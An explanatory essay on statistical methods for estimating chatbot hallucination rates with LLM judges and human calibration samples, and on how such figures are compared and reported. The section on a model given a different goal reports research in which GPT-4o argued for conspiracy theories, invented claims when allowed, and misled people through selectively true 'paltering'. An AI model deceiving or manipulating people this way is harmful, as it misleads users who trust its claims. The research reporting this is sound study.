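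Different combinations of mistakes can also produce the same error rate. Suppose only 1 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra's claims were false, and the judge caught 80 percent of them but flagged 3.5 percent of the true claims. The judge would report an error rate of 4.3 percent, and more than four out of five flagged claims would be true. Now suppose 8 percent of the claims were false, and the judge missed half of them but flagged only 0.3 percent of the true ones. It would again report 4.3 percent. To tell these cases apart, people would have to check some of the claims the judge accepted as well as some it flagged.

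*NewsBench* (2026) compares AI judges with experts who checked claims in AI-written news reports. The judge was considerably more reliable when it confirmed a claim than when it called one false. Agreement with the experts, measured by F1 score, averaged 0.69 across the labels, where 1 is perfect. A judge gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the claims that deserve a label and rarely gives the label to others.

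A fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60 percent of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For example, the judge rightly rejected a claim that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, although some remained. Counting these cases, about 85 percent of the judge's "false" verdicts were correct or defensible, compared with a little over 60 percent without them. The experts' labels are also an imperfect standard, because agreement among the experts was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39).

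These percentages do not apply directly to a persuasion study with very few false claims, where a larger share of the flagged claims would probably be true.

The web had also changed between the two checks. A claim that was hard to verify in May 2025 may have been easy to verify in August 2026 because someone had since published a report on it. Other pages may have disappeared. Researchers could measure the combined effect of changes in the web and the search tool by running the 2025 claims through the pipeline again. If the same claims scored 5 points higher on average in 2026, part of the apparent improvement would have come from the check itself.

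The judge and the extractor also came from the same company as GPT-5.6 Terra. Models from one developer may have picked up the same misconceptions from much of the same text, so a judge may accept a false claim because it shares the misconception. Searching the web reduces this risk, but the judge's instructions were to use its own knowledge as well as online sources.

The 2025 results are some evidence against strong favoritism toward OpenAI's models. The judge rated GPT-4.5 about as low as a small model from Meta, and rated OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o well below the older one. The judge could still have a smaller bias, since an independent judge might have given OpenAI's models even lower scores. Researchers could test for this by having judges from two or three other developers rate the same random sample of claims. People would still need to check the claims on which all the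 judges agreed, because the judges might all have relied on the same inaccurate website.

### Chatbots compared with human persuaders

A chatbot's error rate is easier to interpret alongside the error rate of people arguing for the same positions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several chatbots with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters. The chatbots were more persuasive than every group of people. Some were also more accurate on average than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

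If a judge wrongly rejects 3 percent of true claims no matter who makes them, it will overstate the error rates of both people and chatbots, but the difference between them will be roughly right. The comparison becomes unreliable if the judge wrongly rejects one group's claims more often. This could happen if people writing quickly make vague statements that are easy to accept, while a chatbot gives exact figures that are easier to refute.

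The chatbots also made far more claims than the debaters did. They made about 37 per conversation, and still made about 12 when the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed. The debaters made about 3. After they practiced against the chatbot and studied their earlier conversations, they made between 4 and 5, an increase of 54 percent.

A more accurate persuader can tell people more falsehoods if it makes more claims. For example, a participant would read about 1.5 false claims on average from a chatbot that makes 37 claims with 4 percent false, but 0.6 from a human debater who makes 3 claims with 20 percent false. Researchers who compare chatbots with people should report the number of false claims per conversation as well as the error rate.

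Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also used the ratings to study why the chatbots were persuasive. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. They suggest that the number of claims drives persuasion, whether or not the claims are accurate. Errors by the judge could account for part of this difference, because rating some models more harshly than others would distort the counts of accurate claims without affecting the total counts.

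Participants rarely seemed to notice inaccuracies. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with how strongly participants felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Random mistakes in the accuracy ratings would weaken this correlation, but probably not by much. Even if half of the variation in the ratings were noise, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.07. Researchers therefore can't rely on participants' impressions instead of checking the claims.

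## Correcting a language model's ratings with a human-checked sample

Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 claims, of which 100 are false. An LLM judge flags 80 of the false claims, but it also flags 297 (3 percent) of the 9,900 true ones. Those 377 flags give an estimated error rate of 3.8 percent, when the true rate is 1 percent.

The same judge would distort the error rate much less if errors were common. If 20 percent of claims were false, its ratings would give an error rate of 18.4 percent. The judge overstates the error rate when the true rate is below about 13 percent and understates it when the true rate is higher.

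Researchers can correct the reported rate if people also check some of the claims that the judge rated. The claims that people check are called a calibration sample.

### The misclassification correction

The judge's sensitivity, or detection rate, is the share of false claims it flags (here 80 percent). Its specificity is the share of true claims it accepts (97 percent), and its false-flag rate is the share of true claims it flags (3 percent). Some papers define a correct answer as the positive result, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity.

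Let e be the true error rate, d the detection rate, f the false-flag rate and q the rate the judge reports. The judge's flags come from false claims it caught and true claims it wrongly rejected:

q = e × d + (1 − e) × f = f + e × (d − f)

Solving for e gives the correction:

e = (q − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this is (3.77 − 3) / (80 − 3), or 1 percent. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for correcting a language model's ratings.

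When errors are rare, the calculated error rate depends far more on the judge's false-flag rate than on its detection rate. If the researchers believed that the judge caught 60 percent of false claims when it actually caught 80 percent, they would calculate an error rate of 1.4 percent instead of 1 percent. If they believed that it flagged 2 percent of true claims when it actually flagged 3 percent, they would calculate an error rate of 2.3 percent.

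The formula also works for scales with more than two verdicts, such as true, misleading and false. Researchers need to know how often the judge gives each verdict to claims that belong in each category. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that favored the middle of a six-point scale. It put 312 of 1,000 items in a category that should have had 250, and the correction reduced the count to about 265. But each category needs enough human-checked claims, and these are hard to get for a rare category.

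### Uncertainty in the calibration sample

Researchers have to estimate the judge's detection and false-flag rates, and both estimates are uncertain. Suppose human checkers find 100 true claims in the calibration sample, and the judge flagged 3 of them. The exact 95 percent interval for the false-flag rate runs from 0.6 to 8.5 percent. The corrected error rate in the example would be 4 percent at the low end of that interval and −6.6 percent at the high end. The formula gives a negative rate whenever the judge flags a larger share of the true claims in the calibration sample than of all claims in the study.

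The approximate variance of the corrected rate has three parts, one for each estimate. If the judge rated n claims, and the calibration sample contains a true claims and b false ones, it is:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/a + e² × d(1 − d)/b] / (d − f)²

With 10,000 judged claims and a calibration sample of 100 true and 100 false claims, the middle term accounts for almost 99 percent of the variance, so having the judge rate another million claims would barely reduce it. All three terms are larger when the judge is poor at telling true claims from false ones, because the denominator is smaller.

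Lee and colleagues use this variance to build a confidence interval, with an adjustment for small samples. Before calculating the judge's rates, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of calibration claims. They make a similar adjustment to the reported rate, shift the center of the interval slightly, and cut off anything below 0 or above 100 percent. In the example, the interval runs from 0 to 4.6 percent. It contains the true rate of 1 percent, but also the uncorrected rate of 3.8 percent.

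Simulations tested the method on a judge that caught 70 percent of wrong answers and flagged 10 percent of correct ones. Each simulation had 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration answers, and there were 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true accuracy rates. Intervals around the judge's raw figure almost never contained the true rate, except at a few accuracy rates where the judge's mistakes nearly canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95 percent of the time. The true rates were five percentage points apart, so the simulations didn't test error rates between 0 and 5 percent, the range that matters most for an accurate chatbot.

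Researchers can shorten the interval by choosing how many true and false claims to include in the human-checked sample. Lee and colleagues suggest checking a small pilot sample first, perhaps ten of each, and using the results to divide the remaining checks between true and false claims. For the judge in the example, their rule gives about ten true claims for every false one.

Nobody knows which claims are false until someone checks them, so if 1 percent are false, people would have to check about 4,000 to find 40 false ones. Checking only the claims that the judge flagged would be faster, but the judge would then seem to have caught every false claim. Researchers could plant invented falsehoods instead, although these may be easier for the judge to catch than the chatbot's own errors.

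### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating its detection and false-flag rates. People check a random subset of the claims, and the researchers calculate:

estimate = judge's average for all claims + average of (human rating − judge's rating) in the subset

Suppose the judge flags 4 percent of 10,000 claims as false. People check a random sample of 400 from all 10,000 and find 4 false (1 percent), while the judge flagged 18 of the same 400 (4.5 percent). The judge's figure was 3.5 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for all the claims is 4 − 3.5, or 0.5 percent.

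The estimate is lower than the 1 percent that people found because the judge flagged a larger share of claims in the subset than in the full set. This suggests the subset happened to contain unusually many suspicious claims. The method also works for scores from 0 to 100, since it needs only the average difference between the human and judge scores.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate. With n judged claims and a separate random sample of m claims that people also check, it is:

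variance of the judge's ratings / n + variance of (human − judge) / m

In the example, suppose the judge flagged 3 of the 4 false claims, which means it also flagged 15 true ones. The two terms give a margin of error of about 2 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5 percent. The same kind of calculation using only the 400 human ratings would give a margin of about 1 point. Using the judge roughly doubled the margin because its ratings differed from the human ratings on 16 claims, in a sample with only 4 false ones.

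A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human average in the subset + λ × (judge's average for all claims − judge's average in the subset)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's ratings. The estimate's variance is lowest when λ is n/(n + m) times the covariance between the human and judge ratings, divided by the variance of the judge's ratings. In the example, the best λ is about 0.16, which gives an estimate of 0.9 percent.

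### When the judge adds information

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula that shows how much a judge can help. If r is the correlation between the human and judge verdicts, the variance with the best weight is approximately:

[e(1 − e)/m] × [1 − r² × n/(n + m)]

The first part is the variance from human checks alone. If the judge flags true and false claims equally often, r is 0 and the second part is 1, so the judge's ratings don't reduce the variance, however many claims it rates. In the example with 400 checked claims, r² is about 0.12, and the judge reduces the variance by 11 percent, as much as about 50 extra human checks would.

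The correlation also depends on how common errors are. The table uses the original judge, which catches 80 percent of false claims and flags 3 percent of true ones. In each case, people check 400 random claims and the judge rates a very large number. The table gives the number of random claims people would have to check without the judge to get the same precision.

| True error rate | Misclassification correction | Basic prediction-powered inference | PPI++ with the best weight |
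|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 80 | 130 | 480 |
| 5% | 320 | 500 | 720 |
| 20% | 690 | 1,000 | 1,090 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, the misclassification correction with 400 human checks gives an estimate only as precise as one from 80 human checks alone. The researchers would do better to discard the judge's ratings and report the human results. If the judge detected 80 percent of false claims, it would have to flag fewer than about 0.5 percent of true claims for the correction to beat human checks alone. These are large-sample approximations, and the first row is especially rough because 400 claims would contain only about four false ones.

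Chen and colleagues proved that basic prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the misclassification correction in large samples, provided the calibration sample is random. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two models. Their calibration sample was a tenth of the votes, fewer than 50 for each pair of models. The 90 percent intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the misclassification correction and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. The win rates were close to 50 percent, and their simulations covered rates from 10 to 90 percent, so neither test involved rare errors.

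A judge's overall rate can be nearly right even when its ratings add little information. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) studied a chatbot that answers an investment fund's questions about company documents. Annotators found that 12 to 20 percent of its sentences contained a hallucination, meaning something that did not follow from the cited sources. GPT-4o's rates were within 6 percentage points of theirs. But PPI++ gave almost the same estimates and margins of error as the human ratings alone, because GPT-4o and the annotators often disagreed about which sentences were wrong.

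To get more from a small calibration sample, Shen and colleagues restrict the judge's detection rate and false-flag rate to values that the sample makes plausible. Within those limits, they search for the combination of these two rates and the error rate that best fits all the data. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the average squared error of the estimate by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Applying the method separately at different levels of judge confidence reduced the squared error by up to about 30 percent. If the limits exclude the judge's real rates, however, the estimate will have a bias that more data won't remove. When errors are rare, most of this bias comes from wrong limits on the false-flag rate.

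### Using the judge's confidence to choose claims

When claims are selected at random, people spend most of their time checking claims that the judge got right. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, instead have people check more of the texts on which a language model is likely to be wrong. They ask the model to label each text and state the probability that its label is correct. As human labels come in, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors from its stated confidence. They select each text for human checking with a probability proportional to the square root of the predicted squared error.

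The human ratings then need weights, as in a stratified sample. Suppose the judge's confidence is low for 1,000 of 10,000 claims and high for the other 9,000. People check 200 claims from each group, so each checked claim represents 5 claims in the low-confidence group and 45 in the high-confidence group. If they find 11 false claims in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimated total is 11 × 5 + 1 × 45 = 100 false claims. That is an error rate of 1 percent, whereas a simple average would give 3 percent.

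Each weight is 1 divided by the claim's probability of selection. The full method combines these weights with the judge's ratings:

estimate = average over all claims of [λJ + (H − λJ) × c/π]

The corrected rating for each claim is J + (c/π)(H − J), where J is the judge's rating, H is the human rating, π is the probability that people would check the claim, and c is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. For unchecked claims the second term is zero, so H isn't needed. Because c/π averages 1 over repeated draws, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is badly biased.

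People have to check some of the claims the judge is certain about, because weighting can't make up for claims that had no chance of being selected. If they check very few of these, finding one false claim can change the estimate a lot. With 200 checks, finding no false claims in the confident group would have lowered the estimate to 0.55 percent, and finding two would have raised it to 1.45 percent.

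Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness, stances on an issue and political bias in the media. In each setting, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25 percent, and the model's stated confidence correlated with its accuracy. That correlation may not hold for fact-checking, where a model can report high confidence in a falsehood because a popular website repeats it.

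More elaborate selection does not always help. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the predictions after each batch of human labels and uses the new predictions to choose the next items from all those remaining. On eight datasets, this was usually more precise than an earlier method that considered items in a fixed order and could not return to one it had skipped. But it sometimes did worse than ordinary prediction-powered inference or even uniform random sampling. The standard variance formula also occasionally produced intervals that were too narrow, so Wu and colleagues added a correction for small samples.

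### Calibration samples that don't match the study

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average mistake is the same in the calibration sample as in the full set of claims. Suppose researchers save money by using an old calibration sample in which 20 percent of claims were false. The judge in the first example would flag 18.4 percent of all claims in that sample, so the correction would add 1.6 percentage points. In the new study, this would raise the judge's estimate from 3.8 percent to 5.4 percent, further from the true rate of 1 percent.

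The misclassification correction would still give 1 percent, because it uses the judge's detection and false-flag rates, which have not changed in this example. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but acknowledge that those rates may also change if, for example, the new answers are longer or have a different style.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that calibrating a judge on one chatbot and applying the correction to another can badly distort a comparison between them. In an invented example, 2 percent of chatbot A's claims and 1 percent of chatbot B's are false. The judge catches 80 percent of both chatbots' false claims, but it also flags 3 percent of A's true claims and 5 percent of B's, perhaps because B cites more obscure facts. It therefore flags 4.5 percent of A's claims and 5.8 percent of B's. If the researchers calibrate the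 judge on A and use the result for both, the corrected rates are 2 percent for A and 3.6 percent for B, which makes the more accurate chatbot look much worse.

Fiedler found a reversal of this kind with real data. He had judges grade answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges distinguished right from wrong answers about equally well for both models in mathematics, but much better for Qwen in biology. One comparison that reused a calibration sample then gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

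He recommends calculating d − f, known as Youden's J, for each model and checking whether it differs between them. Models can share a calibration sample only if the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero, but that alone does not justify sharing. The check requires human ratings for every model, which is much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

Youden's J is also too coarse a summary when errors are rare. A judge that catches 80 percent of false claims and flags 3 percent of true ones has a J of 0.77, the same as a judge that catches 77.2 percent and flags 0.2 percent. At an error rate of 1 percent, the first can reduce the variance of the PPI++ estimate by about 16 percent and the second by about 61 percent. Researchers should therefore publish, for each model, the percentage of false claims the judge catches and the percentage of true claims it flags.

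A judge may rate models differently for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an answer's length and the family of the model that wrote it can influence a judge's decision. A calibration sample should therefore include every model, topic and strategy in the study, unlike the 198 messages in the 2025 persuasion study, which all came from one version of GPT-4o.

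If the judge has the same error rates in two experimental groups, researchers need only d − f to correct the difference between the groups' measured rates. With true rates of 1 and 3 percent, the judge in the first example would give measured rates of 3.77 and 5.31 percent. Dividing the difference of 1.54 points by d − f gives the true difference of 2 points.

### Designing the calibration sample

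Researchers should write the judge's instructions before they draw the calibration sample, or test them on claims outside it. If they try 20 versions and keep the one that agrees best with people on the 400 calibration claims, the judge will probably agree less well with people on the remaining claims. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to develop a prediction model and to correct it makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

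The formulas also treat the calibration claims as independent. If the claims come from whole conversations and the design effect is 2.1, 400 of them give only about as much precision as 190 independent claims.

All of these methods treat the human ratings as correct, even though trained fact-checkers often disagree, so any human errors in the calibration sample carry over to the estimate for the full set. The people checking these claims should not see the judge's verdicts, because seeing them could make the judge look more accurate than it is.

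Very good agreement between people and the judge can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. If they give the same verdict on all 400 claims, the observed variance of their differences is zero, and the usual interval for prediction-powered inference does not account for possible disagreement on other claims. By the rule for samples without errors, they could still disagree on up to about 0.75 percent of all claims. That is too much uncertainty to leave out when a chatbot's error rate is near 1 percent, so researchers should also publish the number of false claims people found and an exact interval based on the human ratings alone.

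## From one study's accuracy figure to a model's hallucination rate

Suppose researchers randomly sample a chatbot's claims, correct for the judge's mistakes, and find that 1 percent of the claims in their experiment were false. That figure describes one chatbot doing one job. Readers usually want to know, more broadly, how often the model behind the chatbot hallucinates, meaning that it presents something false as fact.

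### When the figure carries over

A model's overall error rate is the average of its error rates for each kind of use, weighted by that use's share of the model's claims. A study usually estimates the error rate for only one kind of use. Suppose debates about conspiracy theories produce 1 percent of a model's claims, and 1 percent of those claims are false. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.01 percent, if all the remaining claims are true, to 99.01 percent, if they are all false. The second figure is implausible only because of what we know about the model from other sources.

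The study's accuracy figure is most likely to apply to another setting when the model version, instructions, topics, language, tools and users are all the same.

In 2024, Costello and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know whether other models would be as accurate as GPT-4 Turbo. Newer models are not always more accurate. In the 2025 persuasion study, a higher proportion of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate than of GPT-3.5's.

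The instructions include everything that researchers send the model before the conversation starts. GPT-4 Turbo received each participant's theory, their reasons for believing it and a rating of how strongly they believed it. Someone who opens an ordinary chatbot and types "was the moon landing fake" provides none of this.

The conversations were in English, which probably makes up more of the model's training text than any other language. GPT-4 Turbo also had no web access. A chatbot that can search may give more recent figures, but it can also misreport a page or cite the wrong one, errors that GPT-4 Turbo had little opportunity to make.

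The participants were not typical users. Costello and colleagues screened out people whose writing was incoherent, and in their second study they turned away anyone using a phone. The model therefore received fairly clear messages, often with several sentences of explanation. It may be less accurate when people send incomplete questions from their phones.

Some of these differences may not matter. But fact-checking a random sample of a few hundred claims from the new setting gives much better evidence of the hallucination rate there than arguing that the two settings are similar.

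### Why conspiracy theories may be an easy subject

TechRadar's *Can AI make you less gullible or is it a conspiracy?* reports that the researchers attribute the high accuracy to training data that included much of the internet's extensive material on conspiracy theories. People have argued about the Kennedy assassination for more than 60 years. Books, official reports and websites repeatedly answer the same objections, so GPT-4 Turbo had probably processed the standard rebuttals many times in training.

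*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a mathematical reason why repetition matters. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then after initial training a model should be expected to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Facts about less prominent people and events are more likely to be this rare. This may partly explain why Wikipedia supported only 58 percent of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies in the *FActScore* study.

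A chatbot in a debate also has some choice about which facts to use. If a participant mentions an obscure witness to the Kennedy assassination, the model can reply with the well-known findings about the rifle, or with a general point about how hard it is to keep a secret. If a quiz asked who employed the witness, the model would have to name the employer or admit that it didn't know. A model can therefore argue accurately about a subject without knowing many of its details.

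The less familiar theories outside the 2024 study's topic clusters were probably harder for GPT-4 Turbo, but the fact-checker may not have read any conversations about them.

### The same model with a different goal

It was also easier for GPT-4 Turbo to be accurate because it was assigned to argue against conspiracy theories, and most of the good evidence about the moon landing or the Kennedy assassination supports that side. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the topics stay the same and the side changes.

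In these 2026 experiments, GPT-4o argued for or against a theory that the participant was unsure about. All 2,724 participants across the three experiments had rated their belief in their theory between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Perplexity's Sonar scored each of GPT-4o's claims from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true).

Standard GPT-4o's claims scored 89 on average when it argued against a theory and 77 when it argued for one. Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, differences between participants or theories are unlikely to explain the gap. The claims of a version without safeguards averaged 79 when it argued against a theory and 70 when it argued for one.

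In the third experiment, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its averages rose to 91 when arguing against a theory and 90 when arguing for one. This comparison is a little weaker because the participants came from separate experiments, but a change of participants would not easily explain a 13-point rise on one side and a 2-point rise on the other. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model could have avoided many of the false claims it made without the instruction. An error rate therefore depends on the researchers' instructions as well as the model's ability.

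The earlier figures don't describe ordinary use of GPT-4o either, because users rarely tell a chatbot that it may lie. In the first experiment, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence, and the researchers kept the instructions for the second as similar as possible.

Models do not always argue for the side they are assigned. Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* (2024) reports that when participants in the original study named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's mind-control program, GPT-4 Turbo confirmed it and offered more evidence. In the third experiment of 2026, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. This could have raised the average score only slightly. If the claims in those conversations averaged 91, the claims in the others would still have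 averaged almost 90.

A model can score high on individual claims and still leave people with an inaccurate picture. When instructed to be truthful, GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories using claims that were nearly all accurate, often by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, an existing term for misleading people with true statements.

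Even for the same experiment, the error rate depends on how the researchers report it. Costello and colleagues report that in the first experiment, 19.7 percent of claims scored below 40 when the model argued for a theory and 10 percent did when it argued against one. Another version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, gives 26.5 and 11.8 percent. The figures probably differ because the second version concentrates on substantive claims. It counts 12 to 13 per conversation, while the first version counts about 40 claims of all kinds.

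### Faithfulness in summaries

In the 2024 study, Costello and colleagues supported their fact-check with a figure from outside the experiment. They wrote that only 2.5 percent of the claims GPT-4 Turbo made when summarizing text were hallucinations, citing a public leaderboard run by the software company Vectara.

Vectara asks each model to summarize each article in a collection. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The 2.5 percent is therefore a share of summaries, not of claims. If every summary contained five claims and errors occurred independently, about 0.5 percent of claims would be wrong. Treating the 2.5 percent as a share of claims made GPT-4 Turbo look less accurate than it was on this test.

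The difference in task matters more. Vectara tells the models to use only the information in the article, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had to rely on its internal knowledge in the conspiracy debates. A model could reproduce facts from an article accurately and still get many wrong without one, so the 2.5 percent figure is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's claims in the debates were accurate.

The choice of articles also has a large effect on the hallucination rate. In August 2025, the best model on Vectara's original leaderboard had a rate of 0.6 percent. Later that year, the company replaced the original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones, including longer texts and technical manuals. When the new leaderboard launched, the lowest rate was 3.3 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A low rate on this test does not show that a model knows more, because Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model,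 had a rate of 13.6 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10 percent.

Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarize. On the August 2025 leaderboard, Kimi K2 had a hallucination rate of 1.1 percent but summarized only 89.5 percent of the articles. If it declined the difficult ones, its rate would have been higher on the full set.

The detector makes mistakes too. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, researchers at Vectara describe the limitations of existing detectors and propose an LLM judge, FaithJudge. Giving the judge examples of hallucinations labeled by people substantially improves its ratings.

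### Short factual questions

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests what models can recall without looking anything up. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the test has 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software engineering. A language model grades the answers.

Unusually, the published hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

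In early October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, with 68 percent of the questions answered correctly, and an overall score of 46. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10 percent. Its hallucination rate would then be 22 out of the 32 percent it did not answer correctly, or roughly 70 percent. A reader who saw only the 70 percent might conclude that most of what the model says is false, although it answered only about 22 percent of all the questions wrongly.

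A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often, without knowing any more facts. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, but a related model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest overall score, 54. The best score about five months earlier, in late April, was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so figures for "AI" as a whole can go out of date quickly.

### News answers and everyday traffic

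The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) tested a more familiar use of chatbots, answering questions about the news, in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

The 45 percent figure is not a hallucination rate, because the journalists assessed sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion as well as accuracy. Of the answers, 31 percent had missing, misleading or incorrect sources, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. A chatbot that gave a true account of an election but linked to the wrong article could fail this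 test and pass the one in the conspiracy study.

News is a harder subject than a decades-old conspiracy theory because the facts may have changed since the model's training and the first reports may be wrong. Each rating also covers a whole answer, which may contain many claims. All the answers date from 2025, so the results do not describe the chatbots people use now.

Developers know what people ask their models, so they can check claims from something closer to general use. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. An LLM judge with web access then extracted and checked the claims in their answers. It marked minor or major errors in 4.5 percent of the claims from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 12.9 percent of those from GPT-4o. It marked at least one major error in 4.8 percent of the answers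 from GPT-5 in that mode and 20.6 percent of those from GPT-4o.

These figures are the most likely to describe ordinary use, but only for ChatGPT in 2025. Outsiders cannot repeat the check without the prompts. People who rated the claims independently agreed with the judge's verdict only 75 percent of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and reported that the judge tended to find real errors that people had missed. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of the claims makes an error rate of 4.5 percent quite uncertain.

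### Comparing the figures

Across the checks that included GPT-4o, its error rate ranged from 4.5 percent, when the standard version argued against conspiracy theories, to 38 percent, when the model used the information strategy in the 2025 persuasion study. The checks used different versions of GPT-4o, different judges and different rules, so we can't tell how much of the range comes from each. Quoting just one of these figures as GPT-4o's hallucination rate would give a badly incomplete picture.

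The table compares the main checks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result from August 2026 is the most recent one for a persuasion study.

| Check | Task | Unit | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Argue against conspiracy theories from memory | Claim | One fact-checker | GPT-4 Turbo: 0 of 128 false, 1 misleading |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026 | Argue for British policies | Claim | GPT-4o with web search | GPT-5.6 Terra: 4.3% inaccurate |
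| Vectara, late 2025 | Summarize an article | Summary | Detection model | Gemini 3 Pro: 13.6% inconsistent with the article |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Answer expert questions from memory | Question not answered correctly | Language model | Claude Fable 5.1: roughly 70% answered wrongly |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | Answer questions about the news | Answer | Journalists | Four chatbots: 45% with a significant problem |
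| OpenAI, 2025 | Answer everyday prompts with web access | Claim | Language model with web access | GPT-5 in reasoning mode: 4.5% with an error |

The results range from 0 to about 70 percent, but that does not make any of them wrong. Someone choosing a tool to summarize contracts should look at a test of summaries, preferably of contracts. Someone planning a chatbot to argue with conspiracy theorists would learn more from the two persuasion studies, and most from a new check of the model they plan to use.

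### How the 128-claim result was reported

TechRadar reported that a fact-checker had evaluated 128 claims made during the 2024 study and that they were 99.2 percent accurate. That is correct for those 128 claims, if misleading claims count as inaccurate, but the decimal place suggests more precision than the check had. One more misleading claim would have lowered the figure to 98.4 percent, and one fewer would have raised it to 100. Even if the claims had been a random sample, the result would have been compatible with an error rate of more than 4 percent. Reporting the result as "127 of 128" makes the small sample size clear.

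Popular Science was more careful in telling readers that the fact-checker had not examined all of the chatbot's thousands of responses. But it described the claims as coming from "a representative sample of the conversations". In the paper, Costello and colleagues refer only to "representative example conversations", which may be conversations that someone considered typical.

Popular Science also reported, accurately, that the fact-checker considered none of the claims outright falsehoods. Shortening this to "the chatbot gave no inaccurate responses" would leave out the misleading claim, change the unit from claims to responses, and extend the result to thousands of messages that nobody had checked.

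IO+'s *AI chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports all three ratings correctly, but presents the accuracy of the information as one reason the chatbot was so effective. The fact-check can't establish that. To find out whether accuracy made the chatbot more persuasive, researchers would have to compare it with a less accurate but otherwise similar chatbot.

MIT Sloan's press release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), describes the conversations as "evidence-based" but does not say that anyone had checked the evidence. The journalists who reported the 128 claims simplified the details, but they gave readers more information for judging the evidence.

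Costello and colleagues acknowledged that they could not ensure the accuracy of every claim, but concluded that the fact-check and the Vectara figure gave them reason to believe the information was "largely accurate". This judgment is reasonable, and much weaker than "99.2 percent accurate". Later in the paper they were less cautious, writing that GPT-4 had demonstrated "high accuracy" without repeating how few claims the fact-checker had examined. Pennycook was more guarded with reporters. "There might be some cases where it's not high quality," he said, according to Popular Science, though he thought people were better off with the information than without it.

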